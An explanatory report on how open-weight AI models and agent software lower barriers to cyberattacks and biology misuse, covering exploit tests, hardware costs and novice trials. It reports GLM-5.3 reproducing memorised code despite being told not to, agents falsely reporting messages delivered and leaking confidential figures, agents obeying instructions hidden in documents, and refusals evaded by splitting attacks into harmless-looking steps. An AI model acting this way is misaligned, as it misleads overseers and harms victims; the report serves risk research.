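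In October the security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route of attack, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three scenarios at least once and refused none. In those three it moved between several machines in the simulated network and wrote and repaired its own tools. This was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model, although AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. Completing a scenario at least once shows that success is possible, but not how often an attacker could count on it.

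Irregular also found a reason to distrust tests in which it planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that it examined, GLM-5.3 had reconstructed code from memory, sometimes for an early clue and sometimes to confirm what it had already found. A model that can reproduce the original code can use it to locate the change. This would not help with a flaw that was in the original all along, so scores on planted flaws probably overstate how well a model finds real ones. Closed models also reconstruct code from memory, so the comparison between open and closed models may be less distorted than the scores themselves.

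GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorized code to reach the expected answer, even though Irregular had explicitly told it not to reproduce such code. This matters to untrained users as well as testers, because a user who cannot follow an agent's work has little besides instructions to control it with.

### How far open-weight models lag

AISI measures the capability lag by finding the closed model that did about as well as the open-weight one and comparing their release dates. CAISI and the research group Epoch AI first combine several benchmarks into one scale. CAISI uses a technique inspired by item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

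odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time (odds of ten to one), and a model 200 points higher about 76% of the time. Kimi K3's position on this scale is less certain than the others' because CAISI had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index, level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI announced the estimate in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

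| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined scale | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, combined scale | GLM-5.3 | The best of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |

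AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the July 2026 figure of 4 to 7 months suggests that open-weight models are catching up. The evidence is thin, because the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on only two models. Epoch AI's later figure falls within the overlap, but it is based on a different measure, so it cannot show that the gap has widened again. Other tests of GLM-5.3 suggest different lags. Its results on Irregular's scenarios followed a pattern that closed models had begun to show with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. In building exploits, it came close to Mythos Preview, which was only four months older.

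Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026, which would mean they are further behind than usual in intrusion. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite. The model matched GPT-5.2 in overall ability, a lag of about six months, but was only four months behind in cyber work. The choice of benchmarks seems able to change the estimated lag by a couple of months, which is a large part of the lag itself.

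This lag is the adaptation buffer that Toner describes, and defenders made some use of it in 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But each one still needed a repair, which then had to reach the software's users.

### From a published fix to a working attack

When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, anyone can read the fix before most users have installed it. The time between publishing a fix and delivering it is called the patch gap. During this gap, a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack users who don't have the update yet. This used to take considerable time and expertise. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*.

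KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that researchers tested whether GLM-5.3 could build attacks on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes in the source code before it ships them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. For each version of Firefox, the researchers gave the model the browser, a few simple tools and all the information that was public on the day of release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and gave it no further help. The model had to recognise which changes concerned security, choose a flaw and build the attack. An attack succeeded if it took a file from the computer of anyone who merely opened a certain web page. The same access could expose saved passwords or let an attacker log in to some of the victim's accounts.

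GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12. Every successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. No company's safeguards, including Z.ai's, interrupted the attacks.

The $1,000 is what an attack costs someone who already has a working set-up. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its work with Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the environment. A criminal could do without the offline copy, but would still have to find out by trial and error how to make the model succeed. The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but they already knew that the patch gap existed and was worth attacking, which a complete beginner may not. However, only one person has to work all this out.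 If that person sells or publishes the set-up, later users pay closer to $1,000.

The six successes are also less independent than they look. Firefox has several layers of protection, and the flaw behind a published fix was not enough to get through them. All the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on the same second flaw, which nobody had made public. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27, and they expect the fix to make such attacks harder. A model with the same ability might therefore do worse against the next six versions, unless it found another flaw to use instead.

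Similar attempts on Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on them too. The $20.40 attack on Chrome that Le Fil IA reports need not contradict this, because attacks can involve very different amounts of work. ExploitBench, for instance, gives the model a known flaw in one component of Chrome, while Epoch AI wanted to get through the whole of a current browser. Ament and colleagues do not consider the failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might have changed the outcome. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, which early benchmark data suggested might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Moonshot AI planned to publish the model's weights in early November.

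The experiment weakens the hope raised by Pilz and colleagues that defenders with the strongest models can fix software flaws before attackers find them. If a weaker, freely available model can turn a fix into an attack within two days, each fix also helps attackers until users have installed it. Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them, and then deliver them faster. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but that still leaves attackers more time than GLM-5.3 needed. Keeping source code closed may not help for long either, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos could recover the same kind of information from finished Windows programs. Epoch AI has not tried that with an open-weight model, and Ament and colleagues do not say whether such models favour attackers or defenders overall.

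Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI and says he is no security expert, doubts that exploits lead so directly to harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he points out that a would-be hacker would still have to put the Firefox exploit on a website, and that finding it is "only one step in a multi-stage process". Some weeks earlier he had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, since GLM-5.3 had reached that level and little seemed to have changed. By October 30, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by this but was "nervous about it".

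He is right about the remaining steps, but some need more skill than others. Putting up a web page and drawing people to it takes far less training than building a browser exploit, the step that used to keep untrained people out. Turning stolen files into money without getting caught is harder, and none of these tests had a model try it.

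## What rented hardware and ready-made agent software contribute

The specialists who tested GLM-5.3 had data-centre processors and knew how to connect a model to its tools. An untrained person has to rent processors or use a smaller model, and rely on ready-made agent software. The research on how much these resources help such a person included no novices, and much of it concerns harmless office work, so it provides only indirect evidence about misuse.

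### Why the largest models do not fit on a home computer

A computer runs a model at full speed only if all the parameters fit in its fast memory. The space they take up is roughly:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

GLM-5.3 has about 743 billion parameters, according to *Agentic attacks can now be done at the price of a laptop* (2026), a blog post by the cyber insurer Resilience. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes, and at that size the model needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory. A typical laptop has 16 to 32 gigabytes, which is one or two percent of that.

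Quantization saves space by storing each parameter less precisely, like rounding a measurement to fewer decimal places. The model loses some ability, mostly on long tasks with many steps. The table gives the formula's results for four open-weight models, in gigabytes.

| Model | Parameters | Two bytes each | One byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 28 billion | 56 | 28 | 14 |
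| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 794 | 397 | 199 |
| GLM-5.3 | 743 billion | 1,486 | 743 | 372 |
| Largest Qwen 3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 4,800 | 2,400 | 1,200 |

Real files are a little larger, and a running model needs extra memory for the text it is processing. Even at half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 is more than ten times too big for an ordinary laptop. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the common formats already use one byte or half a byte per parameter, which leaves hardly any room to shrink the model through further rounding.

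Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion. This reduces calculation but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters. A computer with too little memory can still run such a model, slowly, by leaving the parameters on disk and fetching them as needed. Willison (2026), in *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally*, describes how a programmer ran Qwen3.5-397B this way on a laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory. It produced about 5.5 tokens, or a few words, a second.

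### Renting processors or paying someone to run the model

The H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, cost $34,000 when it came out in 2022, according to Epoch AI. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so GLM-5.3 needs at least five of them at half a byte per parameter, about ten at one byte and about twenty at two. At the original price, five to twenty chips would cost $170,000 to $680,000, not including the servers that house them.

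Renting replaces this purchase with an hourly fee. In mid-October 2026, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower rate, it would take about 17 months of continuous rental for the fees to reach the chip's 2022 price. Renting ten chips for a weekend costs roughly $1,300 to $1,700, about as much as the computing for each of GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. Many individuals could afford that, though it is a lot to spend on an attack that may fail.

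Rents for AI chips do not always fall, because demand exceeds supply. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent for two newer, faster Nvidia chips at roughly $10 an hour in late November. Still, the cost of a given amount of work has dropped steeply over several years because chips and models have become more efficient. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

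Renting a machine avoids the expense of buying one but still takes technical skill. The customer has to install the model, spread it over several chips, keep it working and switch the machine off after use, because idle time is also billed. An inference provider does all of this, keeping the model loaded, sharing the chips among many customers and charging each for the tokens they use. This is how a long attempt on AISI's simulated network could cost as little as $1.19.

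A customer of a hosted model service needs only an account and a program that can send text. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wanted to compare a small Qwen model on his laptop with the largest one, which would take up almost five terabytes at two bytes per parameter. To test the larger model, he sent the same request to a hosted service (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*). An untrained person could do that too. This option requires the least skill, but it also exposes the user most because the provider sees every request.

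### What a laptop can do

Resilience argues that people worry too much about GLM-5.3 and too little about models that people can run without a provider. Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B in August 2026, and people downloaded it three million times in three days. A compressed version fits in 17 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop without an internet connection. Resilience reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored this compressed version above Claude Opus 4.8 on a general index of multi-step work, which is not a test of hacking.

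Resilience sells cyber insurance, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. It concedes in its blog post that, in its own claims data, AI adds to losses mainly by speeding up social engineering (tricking people). This is less demanding than breaking into a network, and a small model may be enough for it.

The post mainly argues that a low success rate offers no protection when an attacker can retry a thousand times for the price of electricity. Retries on a laptop do cost little, but they are slow. Willison got 15 to 30 tokens a second from the same model at home. At 30 tokens a second, a laptop writes about 2.6 million tokens in a day, slightly more than AISI allows for a single attempt at one of its narrow tasks. A thousand attempts of that length would take almost three years. The actual delay would be shorter, because agents read a lot and computers read text faster than they write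 it. Willison also found a setting that raised the speed by about 72%.

Small models have improved quickly. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the policy institute RAND, used scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. Puri averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. Puri then took all the models that had exceeded a given average by a given date and found the size that a quarter of them were at or below. For an average of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

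Developers may tune their models to such tests, as Puri acknowledges, so equally useful models may have shrunk less than the scores suggest. The data are also old. The best model on the leaderboard scored 52%, and the newest Meta Llama model Puri tracked dates from December 2024. A separate comparison by Epoch AI, with data up to August 2025, found a similar trend. Models that fitted on one gaming card costing less than $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI also warns that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimize for particular tests.

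### Simulating the computing behind harmful campaigns

Puri also estimated how much computing four harmful campaigns would need, using a real case to set the scale of each:

- Fraudulent emails to about 1,000 employees, ten each over two weeks, modelled on a 2015 fraud that cost the equipment maker Ubiquiti more than $46 million.
- A network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets on Brexit.
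- About 100,000 fake nude images in roughly a month, modelled on the DeepNude app of 2019.
- A telephone scam in which a cloned voice answers the victim in real time.

For each campaign, Puri ran small models on an older data-centre chip and measured the computation needed to produce one email, image or stretch of speech. The computing power a campaign requires is this amount multiplied by the number of items and divided by the time available. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Puri repeated the calculation with random values from plausible ranges, then widened the result tenfold in both directions. One of the older chips or a powerful Apple desktop computer could handle much of this range, and about ten of the chips would cover even the highest estimates.

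This is good evidence that hardware does not hold back fraud and propaganda made of short texts, voices and pictures, but it does not show that the campaigns would succeed. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough, but acknowledged that this is not fully proven. In the email scenario, the attacker already controls company email accounts, and getting that control may be the hardest part.

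These estimates don't apply to agents that break into networks. Puri's assumptions imply at most 12.5 million tokens for the whole email campaign, before the tenfold margin. AISI allows eight times as many for one run through its simulated network. In a Stanford study reported by Quartz (2026), coding agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and code questions. A laptop that can easily generate a month of fraudulent emails may therefore be far too slow for a long intrusion.

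### What agent software adds

Hardware only runs the model. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, measured what scaffolding contributes by running tests with and without it. They built working copies of five office services, for email, calendars, documents, file storage and team chat, and wrote 44 tasks. Twenty are ordinary, such as updating a duty rota after checking who is on holiday. The other 24 give the agent a chance to do damage, for instance by sending confidential figures to an outsider or obeying an instruction hidden in a document. A program compared each service's records before and after the run, so an agent could not earn points just by reporting success.

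Li and colleagues varied two parts of the scaffolding. The first was a set of skill files, written instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. In this study, they covered how to operate each service and which commands it accepts. The second was a sheet of ten general rules, five on safety and five on working thoroughly. The table shows the range across six models in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program.

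| | Without either part | With both parts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 0–8% | 39–63% |
| Runs on the other 24 tasks with an unsafe action | 0–4% | 7–23% |

In another agent program, the unsafe share reached 33% with both parts. The rates in the first column are low because the agents did little, not because they were cautious. Between 39% and 65% of those runs ended within three steps, and agents without skill files made up commands more than a thousand times. Skill files tended to raise the rate of unsafe actions and the general rules tended to lower it, but a user with harmful aims may not want to keep the rules.

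Once the agents had both parts, the choice of model made little difference. The five best models completed 53% to 63% of the ordinary tasks, and the gaps were small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 63%, and GLM-5, an earlier open-weight model from the maker of GLM-5.3, completed 60%. On these kinds of tasks, good scaffolding can bring a downloaded model level with a closed one. Open-weight models fell further behind on the simulated networks than on narrow tasks, which suggests that this does not hold for long intrusions.

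The jump from almost nothing to 63% also exaggerates what someone else would gain by downloading the same files. Li and colleagues refined their scaffolding on the same tasks they used for the test, and wrote the general rules after studying 1,200 earlier runs, so they treat the improvement as an upper limit for new tasks. The starting point was unusually low as well, because some agent programs come with more built-in guidance. With nothing added, GPT-5.4 completed 1% of the ordinary tasks in OpenClaw and 30% in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, so a novice who installs a finished product gets part of the benefit even without knowing about skill files.

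### Harmless instructions and harmful requests

People write most skill files for innocent purposes, such as publishing a web page or recovering from a failed upload. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, tested whether such files also help an agent carry out harmful requests. They gave five small models the same requests with and without relevant skill files, none of which contained anything harmful. Four are open-weight models of about 20 to 30 billion parameters, small enough to fit on a good laptop after compression.

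Skill files raised accuracy on harmless tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points. On harmful requests, the share of runs with at least one unsafe action also rose by 10.3 points, and the share that achieved the harmful goal rose by 6.1 points. In a comparison of paired runs, 50 of the 151 that were safe without skill files became unsafe with them, and 24 of those 50 still failed to do what the user wanted.

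The increase varied widely across the three sets of tasks. The share of completed harm rose by about 12 percentage points on simulated household tasks, such as putting a mobile phone in a microwave oven, and by 4 points on computer tasks. It rose by just over 2 points on AgentHarm, the set closest to deliberate misuse, which includes fraud and cybercrime. Harmless skill files therefore helped these small models modestly with deliberate misuse. The experiment did not test skill files written for a harmful purpose, which might help more.

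Further experiments suggest that the files increase unsafe actions mainly through the practical steps they contain. Models took unsafe actions in 53% of runs with relevant files, 43% with randomly chosen files, and 39% with unrelated text of the same length. With one model, removing the steps but keeping the descriptions cut the rate by 8 to 19 points, depending on the set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues also let the models improve their files over 100 rounds, judging the files only by how well they helped with harmless work. Accuracy rose by a further 9.6 points, but the rate of completed harm also rose, by 5.4 points. Ordinary improvements to agent software can therefore make the software more useful to criminals without anyone intending it.

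A skill file can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request and better at carrying it out. The experiment does not separate these two effects. Someone using a model whose refusals have already been removed would benefit only from the second, so the 10.3-point gain may overstate how much a skill file would help them.

### What remains difficult for an untrained person

Even with ready-made software and rented machines, someone has to keep the system running. Willison, an experienced programmer, had trouble with his small model at first. It used up its default text limit reasoning about trivial questions, and it took 21 minutes to produce a drawing that took about two with reasoning switched off. He recognised the causes and changed the settings, but a beginner might have concluded that the model did not work. This is probably the weakest of the remaining obstacles, because any chatbot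 will answer harmless questions about settings, and using an inference provider removes most of the need to ask them.

Judging the agent's work is harder. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 sometimes sent a message to the wrong recipient after an error and reported that it had arrived. A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reported a financial figure of $3.2 million as $278,000. An untrained user can easily check some results of an intrusion, such as whether a stolen file opens, but cannot easily tell whether a stalled agent needs another hour or will never succeed, or whether it has already set off an alarm. The ready-made parts can also be insecure. Li and colleagues cite an audit that found security weaknesses in 26.1% of 31,132 skill files shared by users, and a person who cannot read code is unlikely to notice them.

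Staying anonymous may be the hardest part to delegate to software. Resilience points out that anyone can buy a suitable laptop in cash and run the model on it without an account. That keeps the conversation with the model private, but an agent still has to reach its target over a network, and any proceeds have to reach a person. Renting processors also involves a customer account and a payment, whatever identity checks the company makes. The user also relies on the agent to keep information private. Agents in ClawsBench shared whole folders without checking their contents and forwarded internal figures to outsiders. An agent that handled its own user's files this way could reveal his identity, and he might not find out until someone was already looking for him.

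## Experiments with novices

Tests of a model working alone leave out the person who would use it. A beginner may ask the wrong question, reject a correct answer or give up. To find out how much this matters, researchers have given beginners difficult tasks in biology and computer intrusion, and let only some of them use AI. Most of those with AI used it as a chatbot, and some of the results are now out of date because agents can do the work themselves.

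### How an uplift experiment works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. The control group may use the ordinary internet, as any attacker could, and the other group may also use AI models. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be better with computers than people who don't. In large groups, such differences roughly cancel out, so a gap in the results is probably due to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

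Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the model attempts the task with no person involved. This shows whether the novice contributed anything or only passed on the model's answer. If the model does just as well alone, the user's lack of skill hardly matters.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen or break into a stranger's network, so they assign a harmless substitute task. In biology, this has usually been a written test or a plan. But someone can correctly explain how to keep cells alive and still contaminate them, because laboratory work depends partly on manual and visual skills learned through practice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) counts the skill needed for complex procedures among the main barriers to biological weapons. Substitute tasks for computer intrusion can be more realistic because real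 attacks are also carried out on a computer, though practice targets rarely have anyone defending them.

The definition of a novice also varies. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a 2024 experiment at Meta in which 31 of the 62 volunteers counted as novices because they had no background in hacking. All of them worked for a technology company and knew how to use a Linux terminal, a text window for typing commands, so they had much more technical skill than an untrained person.

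Small experiments easily miss a real effect when few people succeed. If 5% of the control group completes a task and AI doubles this to 10%, researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues set a stricter standard, a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be dangerous, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They suggest a fivefold improvement as an example. Many earlier studies were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight participants and another pilot with ten.

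### Biology questions on a screen

The strongest evidence that AI helps novices in biology comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). "Dual-use" means useful for both good and harm, and "in silico" means on a computer. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on longer tasks, mostly one each, either with or without AI.

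The tasks came from eight benchmarks, including tests of virology, molecular biology and general laboratory knowledge. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could consult several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

AI raised novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%, after adjustment for differences between people and questions. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87, but the range is for an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a right answer with AI by the odds without it. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, a long virology task, the control group scored slightly higher, probably because all participants had received the key scientific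 paper and no longer needed help finding it.

Experts using the internet but no AI had also taken four of the benchmarks. Novices with AI outscored them on three, including a virology test on which the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The comparison is not quite fair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. A score of 28% also means that most of the novices' answers were wrong.

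The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%. Some participants overruled correct answers from the models, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. However, on a set of very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a general academic test, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Some of those questions were online in full, and a few participants had identified them, so this result may be unreliable.

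Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. The figure doesn't quite support their conclusion that safeguards hardly hinder this kind of use, because it comes from an AI analysis of what participants wrote. Anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty. Some participants also had experience testing models or writing instructions for them, and some of the benchmarks ask ordinary science questions that models are unlikely to refuse. Still, if safeguards had stopped most participants, their comments and scores would have shown some sign of it.

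### Biology in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. Their organisation, Active Site, had 153 novices work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. But most were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject, so they were better prepared than the general public.

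The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless, and the tasks did not connect into a working procedure. The first task was a warm-up in measuring liquids, the three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the fifth was a measurement. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. One group of 76 had the internet, and the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used it.

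Hardly anyone in either group completed all three core tasks, as the table shows.

| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

With so few successes, the ratio of the two groups' success rates could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is more informative about very large effects, because even the top of the range is well below the fivefold improvement that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a dangerous one.

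The trial also bears on an estimate of epidemic risk by Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. The estimate assumed that AI would enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus. By a standard calculation, the trial's results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7, so an extra 10% looks too high for the chatbots of mid-2025 and eight weeks of work.

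The secondary results modestly favour AI. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The group with AI also grew cells about six days earlier. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them.

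### Why the two biology studies differ

Neither newer models nor safeguards can explain the gap, because both studies mainly used models from mid-2025 and participants in the laboratory faced fewer safeguards.

The written and laboratory results differ partly because the researchers scored them differently. Written tests give credit for each correct answer. The main laboratory measure required success at three tasks in a row, so a person who completed most of the work still counted as a failure. When the researchers counted the steps each person completed, AI helped in the laboratory too.

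The rest probably comes from the work itself. A novice can succeed on a written test by copying the model's answer, and the models answered well, but a laboratory participant had to turn the answer into something that worked. The models' step-by-step instructions were useful for growing cells. For assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not recognize these errors. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner, but were no quicker to make a correct one.

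Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Videos show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them without contaminating them, which is hard to learn from text. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and Hong and colleagues suggest that better training and interfaces might help novices get more from the same models. However, participants who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

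Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI came to think that it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Anyone who relies on the opinions of people who have not tried the task may therefore overestimate the danger.

### Computer intrusion with a chatbot

Few randomised trials have tested real novices at computer intrusion. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes an early experiment, in June 2023, in which people of mixed skill played cyber war games with either ChatGPT or search engines. At Meta, all 62 volunteers attempted a hacking challenge with the internet alone and then a similar one with Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), neither the novices nor the experts improved significantly. There was no clear gain even though practice could have raised scores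 on the second challenge.

The main trial, commissioned by the UK's AISI and run by RAND, came two years later. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with different levels of skill attempted three attack chains on practice systems. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

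Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Most of the trial's estimates are statistically insignificant, so these figures suggest, but do not establish, that novices gain more. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think that AI gave beginners some basic skills and a reason to continue, rather than making them better at every step.

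Safeguards hindered participants more visibly than in the biology study. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed at least three more messages. This slowed them down, so the trial may understate how much the same models could help someone who faced no refusals.

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied cruder attacks of the kind a script kiddie might try. They wrote eight tasks across five categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and divided each into smaller steps that looked harmless on their own. Experts checked that the steps were feasible.

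In the first part of the study, the researchers, rather than novices, gave the steps to ten models from four families. The models rarely refused, and most produced complete, working code, although they identified the safety problem when asked to assess it separately. This exposes a weakness in refusal training, but the researchers had already done the planning. A beginner would have to know the steps of an attack or get an AI model to work them out.

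In the second part, 38 human novices made 101 attempts at the eight tasks, some with AI-generated code and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (range 0.16 to 1.71) and did better on seven of the eight tasks. Che and colleagues also compared the groups task by task and estimated that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This estimate has a range of 46% to 72%, so the second analysis doesn't establish that the code helped.

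Among people who worked under both conditions, the weaker ones gained most. Those in the bottom 60% closed nearly half of the gap to the best performers. This fits RAND's hint about novices, but chance could explain some of it, because people who do badly once tend to do better the next time even without help.

By contrast, IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that in a large hacking competition, AI agents made experienced teams much more productive but were associated with weaker results among less skilled ones. Only 120 of the 1,078 teams used agents, and they had chosen to, so the difference may reflect which teams chose agents rather than the effect of the agents.

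### When an agent does the work

RAND published its trial on May 28, 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, showed that the main result no longer held for the best public tools. They gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both publicly available by April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, including those that almost nobody in the trial had solved in eight hours with a chatbot. Running all the challenges cost less than $20 in total.

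The instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers did little except deal with frozen processes. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same, but this is an inference, because they were researchers themselves and knew that each challenge had a solution. One model also saved time and money by using progress that another had left on a target. Even so, these details can't explain such a large gap. By April 2026 a novice mainly had to wait, rather than understand the chatbot's advice and carry it out as in 2025.

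The agent in this test was a closed model, but in July AISI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 about as capable as Opus 4.6 on narrow intrusion tasks. Most of what Sperisen and colleagues observed was therefore probably possible with a downloadable model by the summer of 2026, and GLM-5.3 has since surpassed GLM-5.2.

A person can still add to what an agent does against a larger target. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 40 penetration testers, people who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. None were novices, but the experiment compares people alone, people with an agent and the agent alone. Testers with similar experience were paired, and one member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical practice network. The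 agent also made one attempt on its own.

| | Testers alone | Testers with the agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
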